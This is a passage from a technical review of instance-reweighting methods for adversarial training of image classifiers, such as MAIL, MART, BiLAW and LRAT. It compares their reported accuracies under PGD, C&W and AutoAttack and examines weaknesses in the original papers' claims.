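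MAIL-AT does not favour images near the decision boundary either. An image exactly on the boundary after the attack has a margin of 0 and gets about 1/75 of the weight of an image with a margin of −0.5, which PGD has pushed well into the wrong class. Mislabelled images can therefore get large weights. If someone has labelled a dog as a cat and the network is sure that it is a dog, the margin is close to −1 and the weight is close to its maximum. Wang and colleagues warn that this may make MAIL more vulnerable to label noise than standard adversarial training.

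### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared the methods under the same four attacks that exposed GAIRAT. These are averages over five runs, in per cent:

| Network | Method | Clean | PGD-100 | APGD-CE | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AT | 84.86 | 48.91 | 47.70 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| ResNet-18 | MAIL-AT | 84.52 | 55.25 | 53.20 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.00 | 52.66 | 52.37 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
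| ResNet-18 | MAIL-TRADES | 81.84 | 53.68 | 52.92 | 52.89 | 50.60 |
| WRN-32-10 | AT | 87.80 | 49.43 | 49.12 | 53.38 | 48.46 |
| WRN-32-10 | MAIL-AT | 84.83 | 58.86 | 55.82 | 51.26 | 47.10 |
| WRN-32-10 | TRADES | 86.36 | 54.88 | 55.02 | 56.18 | 53.40 |
| WRN-32-10 | MAIL-TRADES | 84.00 | 57.40 | 56.96 | 56.20 | 53.90 |

MAIL-AT shows GAIRAT's pattern in a milder form. Under PGD-100 it leads standard adversarial training by 6.34 points on ResNet-18 and 9.43 on WRN-32-10, but under AutoAttack it trails by 0.68 and 1.36 points. As with GAIRAT, the lead disappears when the attack switches from cross-entropy to the logit margin. On ResNet-18, MAIL-AT's accuracy is 4.32 points lower under C&W than under APGD-CE, while standard adversarial training is more accurate under C&W than under APGD-CE. The 0.68-point deficit is close to the spread between runs, since the standard deviation of standard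 adversarial training under AutoAttack was 0.53. On these figures, MAIL-AT is about as robust as the unweighted method, and its large lead under PGD is spurious.

MAIL-TRADES improves on TRADES under AutoAttack by 2.50 points on ResNet-18 but by only 0.50 points on WRN-32-10. The smaller gain could be chance, since the standard deviations are 0.37 and 0.22. MAIL-TRADES also loses more than two points of clean accuracy on both networks. Wang and colleagues recommend it as the default choice and write that MAIL achieved the best or second-best robustness against all four attacks. That claim holds only if one counts MAIL-AT's results for the PGD attacks and MAIL-TRADES's results for C&W and AutoAttack.

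### SVHN and CIFAR-100

On these datasets the same comparison with ResNet-18 gave the following averages, in per cent:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | AT | 93.55 | 54.76 | 46.58 |
| SVHN | MAIL-AT | 93.68 | 65.54 | 41.12 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 93.65 | 55.12 | 45.74 |
| SVHN | MAIL-TRADES | 89.68 | 58.40 | 49.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | AT | 60.13 | 28.69 | 24.76 |
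| CIFAR-100 | MAIL-AT | 60.74 | 27.62 | 22.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 60.73 | 29.83 | 24.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | MAIL-TRADES | 60.13 | 30.28 | 24.80 |

MAIL-AT does worst on SVHN, where it gains 10.78 points under PGD-100 but loses 5.46 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 it trails standard adversarial training under both attacks. MAIL-TRADES gains 3.36 points under AutoAttack on SVHN but loses almost four points of clean accuracy, and it has no advantage on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues describe MAIL's results on the two datasets as the best or comparable, but that doesn't fit MAIL-AT's AutoAttack accuracy on either.

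### Later measurements

Kanai and colleagues trained MAIL alongside their own method, applying the weight to the cross-entropy as in MAIL-AT. They trained an 18-layer network on all three datasets and also a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over three runs. The next table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the AutoAttack accuracy of MAIL and that of standard adversarial training.

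| Dataset and network | Wang and colleagues | Kanai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | −1.4 | −8.6 |
| SVHN, 18 layers | −5.5 | −4.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | −2.3 | −7.0 |

On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, Kanai and colleagues measured 48.0% for standard adversarial training and 39.6% for MAIL. Their figure for standard adversarial training is 3.1 points higher than the MAIL paper's, and their figure for MAIL is 4.6 points lower. Early stopping may partly explain the lower MAIL figure, because they kept the epoch with the best accuracy under PGD-10, which can favour epochs at which PGD works badly.

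The unweighted baseline in the MAIL paper also looks low next to a third set of results. In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 with the same learning rates and weight penalty as Wang and colleagues. Their standard adversarial training reached 47.92% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.90% in the MAIL paper. MAIL-AT's 44.22% is 3.7 points below their baseline, but only 0.7 points below the MAIL paper's own.

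Fakorede and colleagues list the same 44.22% for MAIL-AT, but they probably did not measure it independently. On CIFAR-10, their MAIL-AT figures under PGD-100, C&W and AutoAttack match the MAIL paper's to the last digit, including the standard deviations, although they report four runs per method and Wang and colleagues report five. Their WRN-34-10 figures even match the MAIL paper's WRN-32-10 figures.

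Their results on attacks that the MAIL paper did not use must be new. On CIFAR-10, MAIL-AT is more accurate than standard adversarial training under FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, with 60.11% against 57.88% on ResNet-18 and 64.09% against 61.68% on WRN-34-10. It is less accurate under the four stronger attacks. On ResNet-18 it has 46.83% against 48.92% under FMN, which searches for the smallest successful change, and 44.14% against 47.90% under MDE, another ensemble. On WRN-34-10 it has 58.34% against 60.12% under Square Attack and 59.24% against 61.05% under SPSA, both of which use only the network's outputs. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, MAIL-AT is 0.36 points ahead under PGD-20 and 0.45 behind under AutoAttack.

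The Square Attack result suggests mild gradient masking in MAIL-AT. For standard adversarial training on the same architecture, PGD-100 left 54.45% accuracy, almost six points less than Square Attack, as expected from an attack with full access to the network. For MAIL-AT, Square Attack left slightly less accuracy than PGD-100 (58.34% against 58.86%). Athalye and colleagues list black-box attacks beating white-box ones as a symptom of gradient masking. This evidence is tentative because the PGD figure is one of those that match the MAIL paper.

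### Ablations

Wang and colleagues compared PM-nat and PM-adv on ResNet-18 with each of the three base methods. These are the AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Base method | Equal weights | PM-nat | PM-adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 44.90 | 44.25 | 44.10 |
| MART | 48.40 | 46.70 | 47.20 |
| TRADES | 48.10 | 49.52 | 50.60 |

Both margins did far better than κ, by about 8 points on standard adversarial training. This fits the criticism of κ, but MAIL-AT and GAIRAT also use different weight functions, so the change of measure may not explain the whole improvement. Standard adversarial training and MART were still less robust with either margin than with equal weights. PM-nat is computed without an attack, so PGD's path cannot explain the lower robustness of the PM-nat version of MAIL-AT.

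A second ablation replaced the probability margin in MAIL-TRADES with the logit margin. AutoAttack accuracy fell from 50.60% to 49.20%, still above plain TRADES, and clean accuracy fell from 81.84% to 80.44%. Wang and colleagues conclude that probabilities are the better measure, but the change of scale may matter as much. A probability margin cannot exceed 1, so with γ = 2 and β = 0 no image has a weight below about 0.12. A logit margin of 5 gives a weight of 0.000045. Unless they adjusted γ, the logit version also reduced the weights much more steeply as the margin grew.

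The MAIL paper also tests two other weight functions with TRADES. One is a step function that gives a weight of 0.2 to images with a margin above β and 0.8 to the rest, so no image gets less than a quarter of the weight of another. It reached 50.30% under AutoAttack (standard deviation 0.20), compared with 50.60% (0.22) for the sigmoid. A rule with only two weights therefore did about as well as a continuous one, which weakens the objection that κ takes too few values.

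The hinge function did much worse, at 43.40%, 4.70 points below plain TRADES. The paper prints it as max(0, γ(PM − β)), which gives vulnerable images no weight and the safest images the most. This is the reverse of what MAIL is meant to do, but the accompanying explanation also gives images below β zero weight. Removing one group of images from the KL term was harmful, but whether those were the vulnerable images or the safe ones depends on whether the printed sign is correct.

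The last ablation changed the attack that generates the training images. Wang and colleagues used ordinary PGD, C&W, and the KL attack from TRADES:

| Training attack | MAIL-AT, PGD-100 | MAIL-AT, AutoAttack | MAIL-TRADES, PGD-100 | MAIL-TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55.25 | 44.22 | 54.84 | 49.90 |
| C&W | 65.55 | 37.20 | 57.55 | 50.20 |
| KL | 51.34 | 32.10 | 53.68 | 50.60 |

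MAIL-AT trained on C&W images has the highest PGD-100 accuracy of any CIFAR-10 network in the paper, but its accuracy is 28 points lower under AutoAttack. MAIL-AT's AutoAttack accuracy varies by 12 points depending on the training attack, compared with 0.7 points for MAIL-TRADES.

### Base loss, steepness and the weighted term

It is tempting to conclude from these results that probability margins work with TRADES and fail with standard adversarial training. The experiments do not isolate the base loss, though, because other things change along with it:

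| Method | Term that the weight multiplies | γ | β | Change under AutoAttack (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-AT | Cross-entropy on the attacked image | 10 | −0.5 | −0.68 |
| MAIL-MART | Cross-entropy and penalty on the attacked image | 2 | 0 | −1.20 |
| MAIL-TRADES | KL term | 2 | 0 | +2.50 |

MAIL-MART is a partial control. It uses the same gentle weights as MAIL-TRADES but still loses robustness, so gentle weighting alone does not produce a gain. Perhaps the weight has to be applied to the KL term, but MART differs from TRADES in other ways too, and one result on one network is not enough to confirm this explanation.

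Fakorede and colleagues had the same difficulty with a different weight. In one ablation, they made it proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. This lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of standard adversarial training from 47.92% to 45.48%. It raised that of TRADES from 48.32% to 49.95% but lowered its clean accuracy by 5.6 points. Their published settings, however, are γ = 10 for standard adversarial training and γ = 3 for TRADES, so an image at p = 0.5 gets 148 times the weight of an image at p = 1 in standard adversarial training and 4.5 times in TRADES.

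The gain of MAIL-TRADES may also come from a larger KL term relative to the clean cross-entropy. The weights average 1 over the batch, but they are largest for vulnerable images, where the KL term is usually also largest, so weighting increases the average KL term. In the batch of ten described earlier, suppose the KL values are 0.02 for the six safe images, 0.1 for the two on the boundary and 0.3 for the two at −0.5. Equal weights give an average of 0.092 and the MAIL-TRADES weights give 0.140, so the coefficient of 5 acts like one of about 7.6. In plain TRADES, a larger coefficient favors robustness over clean accuracy, and MAIL-TRADES did have lower clean accuracy than TRADES in all four comparisons.

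Wang and colleagues do not report three training runs that would distinguish between these explanations: standard adversarial training with γ = 2 and β = 0, TRADES with γ = 10 and β = −0.5, and plain TRADES with its coefficient raised until its clean accuracy matches that of MAIL-TRADES.

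## Other weighting schemes: MART, learned weights and local reweighting

MAIL's weights helped when they multiplied TRADES's KL term and hurt when they multiplied the cross-entropy on attacked images. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) had weighted a KL term in 2020, before GAIRAT appeared. Other schemes learn the weighting rule during training or spread the weight over several attacks on the same image.

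### MART

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that, strictly defined, adversarial examples are altered versions of correctly classified images only. To see whether misclassified images matter, they trained a small CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training, which left 13% of the clean training images misclassified. They then retrained it several times, changing how they treated either these images or an equally large set of correctly classified ones. Leaving the misclassified images unattacked lowered PGD-20 accuracy drastically, while leaving the other set unattacked had little effect. Using a weaker, one-step attack on the misclassified images made little difference, but adding a KL penalty to their loss clearly helped.

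MART's loss for one image, with x the clean version and x̃ the version after ten steps of ordinary PGD, is

$$-\log p_y(\tilde x)-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(\tilde x)\Big)+\lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde x)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the second penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. The third, the consistency term, penalises differences between the outputs on x and x̃. Its weight, 1 − p_y(x), is a smooth approximation to an indicator of whether the network misclassifies the clean image. The main experiments set λ to 5.

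Suppose the network gives the correct class of a safe photograph a probability of 0.9 before the attack and 0.7 after it, when the strongest wrong class has 0.2. For a vulnerable photograph, the corresponding probabilities are 0.4, 0.15 and 0.6. The first two terms add up to 0.58 for the safe photograph and 2.81 for the vulnerable one, and both sums count in full. The coefficient on the KL term is 0.5 for the safe photograph and 3 for the vulnerable one. Unlike GAIRAT's weight, MART's can shrink only the KL term, so the network is still trained to classify every attacked image correctly.

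On misclassified images, the KL term oddly encourages the model to repeat its wrong answer after the attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues argue that fitting the label directly may be too hard on these images, and that stable output is still useful.

Later papers disagree about whether MART counts as reweighting. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as loss reweighting, whereas *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes it as adding a term and applies the term "reweighting" only to GAIRAT. MART's formula fits the 2023 description better.

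The MART paper predates AutoAttack's wide use and reports PGD and C&W results. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, retrained MART and added AutoAttack. Both papers used a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the best checkpoint for the MART paper and the mean of three runs for the 2024 paper:

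| Source | Method | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zou and colleagues | AT | 52.68 | 50.73 | not given |
| Wang, Zou and colleagues | MART | 58.56 | 54.58 | not given |
| Fakorede, Atsague and Tian | AT | 56.32 | 54.95 | 51.92 |
| Fakorede, Atsague and Tian | MART | 58.10 | 54.51 | 51.11 |
| Fakorede, Atsague and Tian | MAIL | 60.49 | 51.45 | 47.11 |

The two papers report nearly the same results for MART but different results for the baseline. In the original paper, MART beats standard adversarial training by almost four points under C&W, but this advantage disappears when standard adversarial training uses a better recipe. Under AutoAttack, MART scores 0.81 points below standard adversarial training, and MAIL scores 4.81 points below. MART's gap may be smaller because its adversarial terms are unweighted, but no experiment isolates that cause.

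The MAIL paper's low ResNet-18 baseline also makes MART's gain look larger. MART leads that baseline by 3.50 points under AutoAttack, but its 48.40% is only 0.45 points above the 47.95% that Fakorede, Atsague and Tian measured for standard adversarial training. MART did better on TinyImageNet, where it gained 1.27 points under AutoAttack and lost 2.82 points of clean accuracy.

Wang, Zou and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running the gradient-free SPSA attack, which was no stronger than PGD. The 2024 figures show the same pattern, with MART keeping 58.91% accuracy under SPSA and 58.10% under PGD-20. But standard adversarial training keeps 61.05% under SPSA, so MART is less robust than standard adversarial training under that attack.

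### The weighted minimax risk

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, used the probability margin as a weight the year before MAIL did. Their objective, with L the cross-entropy and PM the margin of the attacked image, is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}(x_i+\delta_i)}\,L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)$$

The weights are called learnable because they change with the network's outputs, but α, which sets how steeply they vary with PM, is fixed by hand. Since PM lies between −1 and 1, the largest weight is at most e^(2α) times the smallest, or about 1.2 times for α = 0.1 and 55 times for α = 2.

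The weight sits inside the maximum, so it also affects the training attack. The gradient that PGD follows is

$$e^{-\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}}\big(\nabla_x L-\alpha L\,\nabla_x\mathrm{PM}\big)$$

PGD's sign step discards the positive factor in front, leaving the ordinary cross-entropy direction plus a term with coefficient αL that pushes towards a lower probability margin. For α = 0.1 and a loss of 1, that coefficient is only 0.1.

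Zeng and colleagues wanted to defend against an attacker who chooses vulnerable images more often. They simulated this by counting each test image in proportion to its weight. With α = 2, the accuracy of a TRADES network fell from 53.38% to 19.78%, and their weighted version of TRADES scored 23.62%. The TRADES network's accuracy fell because the misclassified images count about 4.6 times as much as the others in the weighted score, while the attacked images are the same.

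This metric can also improve without the network becoming more robust. Suppose that half the images have a margin of 0.5 after the attack and half have −0.5. With α = 2, the weighted accuracy is 11.9%. Halving every margin changes no predictions but raises the weighted accuracy to 26.9%.

Under PGD-20, the weights added 0.24 points to standard adversarial training and 0.72 to TRADES. Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, later tested the method with AutoAttack on a WRN-32-10, where it scored 40.6%, against 48.0% for standard adversarial training. The weights may not explain a gap this large. Holtz and colleagues give α = 0.1 for their MNIST networks, and if they used the same value on CIFAR-10, no image's weight was more than 22% above any other's.

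### BiLAW

Holtz and colleagues proposed learning the weighting rule. Their method, BiLAW (bilevel learnable adversarial reweighting), starts from a multi-class margin, which lists the correct class's probability minus each class's probability. If a network gives a cat photograph 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for ship, the list is 0, 0.3 and 0.5. They prefer this to a single margin because PGD often pushes an image into a class other than the original runner-up, and does so more often on more robust networks.

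A small auxiliary network with 128 hidden units turns the list into a weight. BiLAW trains it alongside the classifier, and each training step has three parts:

1. Make a trial update of the classifier using the current weights.
2. Measure the trial classifier's loss on attacked images from a held-out validation set of 1,000, and adjust the auxiliary network to lower that loss.
3. Discard the trial update and make the real one with the new weights.

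This is bilevel optimisation, since one optimisation problem sits inside another. The second step pushes up the weight of training image j in proportion to

$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i^{\mathrm{val}}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_j^{\mathrm{train}}$$

The dot product of a training image's gradient and the average validation gradient is positive when an update on that image would also lower the validation loss. For example, in a model with two parameters and an average validation gradient of (1, 0), a training image with gradient (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.8 and gains weight, while one with gradient (−0.2, 0.5) scores −0.2 and loses weight.

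BiLAW's weakness is that it computes its validation loss on PGD images. It therefore learns whichever weights help against PGD, and nothing in the procedure penalises weights that leave the network vulnerable to a margin-based attack. Learning the weights removes the need for a hand-picked formula, but BiLAW still relies on one attack, as GAIRAT does.

These are the CIFAR-10 results on WRN-32-10, in per cent, with a perturbation bound of 0.031. The TRADES coefficient multiplies the KL term.

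| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.9 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| AT, weights taken directly from the product above | 86.6 | 52.8 | 42.9 |
| BiLAW | 87.4 | 57.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES, coefficient 6 | 83.1 | 53.9 | 52.1 |
| TRADES, coefficient 5 | 86.9 | 57.6 | 52.0 |
| BiLAW-TRADES, coefficient 6 | 87.1 | 57.4 | 53.6 |

BiLAW gained 3.4 points over standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. In the same test, MAIL gained 4.0 points and GAIRAT lost 4.6. The MAIL paper, however, reported that MAIL-AT did worse than standard adversarial training on the same architecture. Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the choice of images alone, and they report no variation across repeated training runs. BiLAW-TRADES's 1.5-point lead over TRADES amounts to 15 images.

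The two TRADES rows are also hard to reconcile. Lowering the coefficient from 6 to 5 supposedly raises clean accuracy by 3.8 points and PGD accuracy by 3.7, although a smaller coefficient normally reduces robustness. BiLAW-TRADES has almost the same clean and PGD accuracy as the coefficient-5 network, so its only remaining advantage is 1.6 points under AutoAttack.

An ablation also casts doubt on the multi-class margin. When the auxiliary network received only the image's adversarial loss, clean accuracy was 86.9% and PGD accuracy 56.9%, close to the full method's 87.1% and 57.4%. An ordinary probability margin did worse, with 84.1% and 54.6%. Standard adversarial training beat BiLAW under AutoAttack in three of four settings on MNIST. BiLAW is also slow, taking 104 hours to train the Wide ResNet, though a one-step attack in the reweighting step reduces this to 40.

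Holtz and colleagues also tested whether knowing the weights helps an attacker. They included the weight in the loss that PGD maximizes, as Zeng and colleagues do in training. A small network had 57.3% accuracy under this attack and 56.2% under plain PGD, so including the weight made the attack slightly weaker.

### Local reweighting

*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Ruize Gao, Feng Liu and colleagues, June 2021) attributes GAIRAT's failure to attacks that were not used in training. In a GAIRAT network, about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had weights below 0.2. Gao and colleagues also found that the 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to C&W. An image that is vulnerable to C&W can therefore get a low weight if the weights are based on PGD.

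Their remedy, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks each image in several ways and weights the results separately. For m attacks, the loss of one image is

$$\Big[C-\sum_{j=1}^m\omega_j\Big]_+L(x)+\sum_{j=1}^m\omega_j\,L(\tilde x_j),\qquad \omega_j=\alpha\,(1-V_j)^{\beta}$$

Here x̃_j is the image after attack j, and [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. V is the correct class's probability after the attack for PGD, and the probability margin for C&W. Gao and colleagues used both attacks, with α = 2, β = 0.5 and C = 0.1. A vulnerable image with V = 0.2 under PGD and −0.3 under C&W gets weights of 1.79 and 2.28. A safe image with V = 0.9 and 0.85 gets weights of 0.63 and 0.77. The vulnerable image has about three times the total weight, so LRAT's weighting is far less extreme than GAIRAT's.

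The first term is meant to stop training from discarding an image, but it hardly ever applies at these settings. The two weights add up to less than 0.1 only if the correct class keeps a probability above 99.9% after both attacks. Instead, the mild square root keeps safe images contributing to training.

If LRAT generalises beyond its training attacks, it should improve accuracy under AutoAttack as well as under PGD and C&W. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unweighted method to LRAT, with the TRADES networks measured at epoch 60.

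| Dataset and network | Base method | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | AT | +1.85 | +0.75 | +0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | AT | +1.88 | +1.46 | −0.08 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | AT | +3.79 | +2.57 | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | +1.95 | +1.23 | +0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | TRADES | +2.57 | +0.93 | +0.03 |

In every row, LRAT gains under both attacks it trained on but not under AutoAttack, where every difference is smaller than the standard deviation of LRAT's own score. Those deviations are probably underestimates, because Gao and colleagues describe five repeated tests with different random starts, which would measure variation in the attack and not in training.

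They acknowledge the "minor improvement under AA" and advise training on more kinds of attack. That advice does not follow easily from their results, since AutoAttack's strongest component attacks also lower the logit margin, much as C&W does. They also chose α, β and C by accuracy under PGD, which is an odd criterion for a method intended to handle other attacks.

One of their experiments is evidence against the mismatch explanation. When they trained GAIRAT on C&W images, its accuracy under C&W still dropped. They attribute the drop to κ, which they consider suitable only for PGD, but the result means that training on an attack is not enough to make reweighting robust to that attack.

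In the ResNet-18 ablation, applying the gentler weights to PGD images alone gave 47.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.85 points below standard adversarial training, whereas GAIRAT was 16 points below. Adding C&W images raised this to 47.80%. The best variant, which uses the PGD image in the first term, reached 48.90%, 0.33 points above standard adversarial training. Gao and colleagues did not train on both attacks with equal weights, so their results do not separate the effect of the weights from that of the second attack.

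Their GAIR-TRADES figures are much worse than those in the MAIL paper. On ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy was 35.29%, against 48.15% for TRADES, a loss of 12.86 points compared with 3.70 in the MAIL paper. PGD-20 accuracy rose by 7.64 points, close to the gain that the GAIRAT paper reported for its larger network. This strengthens the suspicion that the MAIL paper tested a different version of GAIR-TRADES, and suggests that an unweighted KL term protects a network less than it appeared to in the MAIL paper.

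### Distributionally robust weights

All the rules so far rest on somebody's choice of formula or on a validation set. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) derives the weights from a worst-case principle called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Zeng and colleagues write the general DRO objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\mathcal{D}':\,\mathrm{divergence}(\mathcal{D}_n,\mathcal{D}')\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}'}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

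where D_n is the training set with equal weights and D′ is the same set with other weights. An imaginary opponent chooses the weights that raise the loss most, subject to a limit on how far they stray from equal. Combined with attacks on the images, this makes the training robust in two senses, hence the name.

A standard version of DRO penalizes the opponent by r times the KL divergence of its weights from equal weights. The opponent's best choice is then to make each weight proportional to e^(L/r), where L is the loss on the attacked image. For cross-entropy, this equals p^(−1/r), where p is the probability the model gives the correct class on that image. An image with p = 0.5 gets twice the weight of an image with p close to 1 when r = 1, and 16 times the weight when r = 0.25.

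Zeng and colleagues had rejected DRO partly because it requires computing the loss on every training image before each update. The 2023 method DONE tracks a running average instead. It treats the attack as an inner optimisation problem and uses a log barrier, which replaces a hard limit with a penalty that grows steeply near it.

The paper concludes that DONE outperforms related methods both on average and against attacks on the weakest data points. Protecting the weakest points is the natural goal for DRO, since the method gives up some performance on easy images to protect hard ones. But DRO determines only the form of the weights, and their values still depend on the losses that the training attack produces. If PGD gets stuck on an image, that image has a low loss and therefore a low weight, as in GAIRAT.

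### A 2024 scheme that favours surviving images

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian took nearly the opposite approach to GAIRAT. They leave the cross-entropy on attacked images unweighted and subtract β times the following quantity from the loss, with β = 3:

$$M=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k}\big(p_k(\tilde x)-p_y(\tilde x)\big)^2}{K-1}}$$

K is the number of classes. M is called the standard-deviation-inspired (SDI) measure because it resembles a standard deviation, but it measures spread around the correct class's probability instead of the mean. Subtracting it encourages the network to put a wide gap between the correct class and the rest.

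An on-off weight applies this term only to images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. On a misclassified image, widening the spread could lower the correct class's probability further. SDI is therefore a regulariser with a per-image switch, not a reweighted loss in the GAIRAT sense. It gives additional training signal to the images that GAIRAT almost ignores.

On WRN-34-10, SDI raised standard adversarial training's accuracy by 0.45 points under PGD-20, 2.54 under C&W and 1.65 under AutoAttack. The gains were larger under C&W and AutoAttack than under PGD-20, the opposite of GAIRAT's pattern. Over three training seeds, AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.92% (standard deviation 0.09) to 53.57% (0.08), a gain of about 14 times the combined deviation. If the deviation were about 0.5, as the MAIL paper found on ResNet-18, the gain would still be four standard errors.

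The other AutoAttack gains over standard adversarial training were 1.61 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 2.31 on CIFAR-100, 1.20 on SVHN and 2.10 on TinyImageNet. The WRN-34-10 result depends little on β, as values from 1 to 4 gave between 53.16% and 53.57%. These results are better evidence than any of the earlier schemes offered, although they come from one team that also trained the baselines. They support the SDI term specifically, since the switch may contribute little of the gain.

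Later work has applied per-image factors further from the loss. In Luo and colleagues' 2026 method, a small network predicts how much of the background's influence to remove from each image's logits.

### The schemes compared

The rows below come from different experiments on CIFAR-10 with Wide ResNets, so each method's gap is best compared with that of its baseline in the same experiment. The gap is PGD-20 accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy, in percentage points. It is wider than the baseline's for MART, the weighted minimax risk, BiLAW and LRAT, and narrower for SDI. For BiLAW-TRADES, whether it is wider or narrower depends on which TRADES network is the baseline. BiLAW also has higher AutoAttack accuracy than its baseline, so a wide gap does not rule out a real gain.

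| Method | Base loss | Weighted term | Training attack | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Gap | Baseline's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART | Cross-entropy plus a penalty on the strongest wrong class | KL term | PGD | 58.10 | 51.11 | 6.99 | 4.40 (AT) |
| Weighted minimax risk | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy on the attacked image | PGD on the weighted loss | 49.5 | 40.6 | 8.9 | 4.0 (AT) |
| BiLAW | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy on the attacked image | PGD | 57.2 | 51.4 | 5.8 | 4.0 (AT) |
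| BiLAW-TRADES | TRADES | KL term | PGD | 57.4 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 1.8 (TRADES, coefficient 6) or 5.6 (coefficient 5) |
| LRAT | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy on each attacked version | PGD and C&W | 55.01 | 46.13 | 8.88 | 6.92 (AT) |
| AT with SDI | Cross-entropy | SDI term, only on images that survive PGD | PGD | 56.78 | 53.57 | 3.21 | 4.40 (AT) |

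## Why reweighting shrinks logit margins, and the SOVR loss

GAIRAT and MAIL-AT both multiply the cross-entropy on an attacked image by a weight that can fall almost to zero, and both lost robustness under AutoAttack in most measurements. Kanai and colleagues attribute this drop to logit margins, arguing that weighting lowers the margins of images with small weights without raising the margins of images with large weights.

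### Margins on attacked training images

Kanai and colleagues trained models with each method, using ten-step PGD and a bound of 8/255. They then attacked the training images, because the instance weights apply to those, and recorded the logit margin of each one. Their paper reverses the sign of the margin, so the figures here are converted to the usual form, in which a positive margin means a correct answer.

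They justify the measurement with a guarantee. Suppose that L_k is the most that the logit of class k can change per unit of ℓ∞ distance between images (its Lipschitz constant). No permitted change can then alter the network's answer on a clean image x if

$$z_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}z_k(x)\;\ge\;\big(\max_k L_k+L_y\big)\,\varepsilon$$

If both constants were 50 and ε were 8/255, a margin above 3.1 would make the image safe. A network can satisfy the condition with large margins or with logits that change slowly.

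With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the histogram of margins has two peaks, one of difficult images near zero and one of easy images with large margins. With MART, GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA, the histogram has a single, sharper peak near zero. So the easy images lost their large margins, and the difficult ones gained little. On SVHN, however, standard adversarial training produced two peaks at epoch 100 but only one at epoch 200.

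The next table gives the average margin at the last epoch and the AutoAttack accuracy in per cent. EWAT (entropy-weighted adversarial training, 2021) puts more weight on images for which the network spreads its probability over many classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 18 layers: margin | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10: margin | AutoAttack | SVHN, 18 layers: margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
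| AT | 3.66 | 48.0 | 6.96 | 51.9 | 7.55 | 45.6 |
| MART | 3.46 | 46.9 | 5.65 | 50.4 | 8.08 | 46.9 |
| EWAT | 2.25 | 48.2 | 5.69 | 51.6 | 9.32 | 47.6 |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 37.7 | 0.72 | 41.8 | 3.91 | 37.6 |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 39.6 | 0.20 | 43.3 | 1.17 | 41.2 |
| MMA | −0.56 | 37.2 | 2.73 | 43.1 | 4.31 | 41.0 |

A margin of 3.66 means that the correct class is about 39 times as probable as its nearest rival, while a margin of 0.26 makes it only 1.3 times as probable. The methods with clearly smaller margins than standard adversarial training lose four to eleven points under AutoAttack. Within that group, though, margin size does not reliably predict robustness. GAIRAT has a larger average margin than MAIL in all three settings but is less robust in each.

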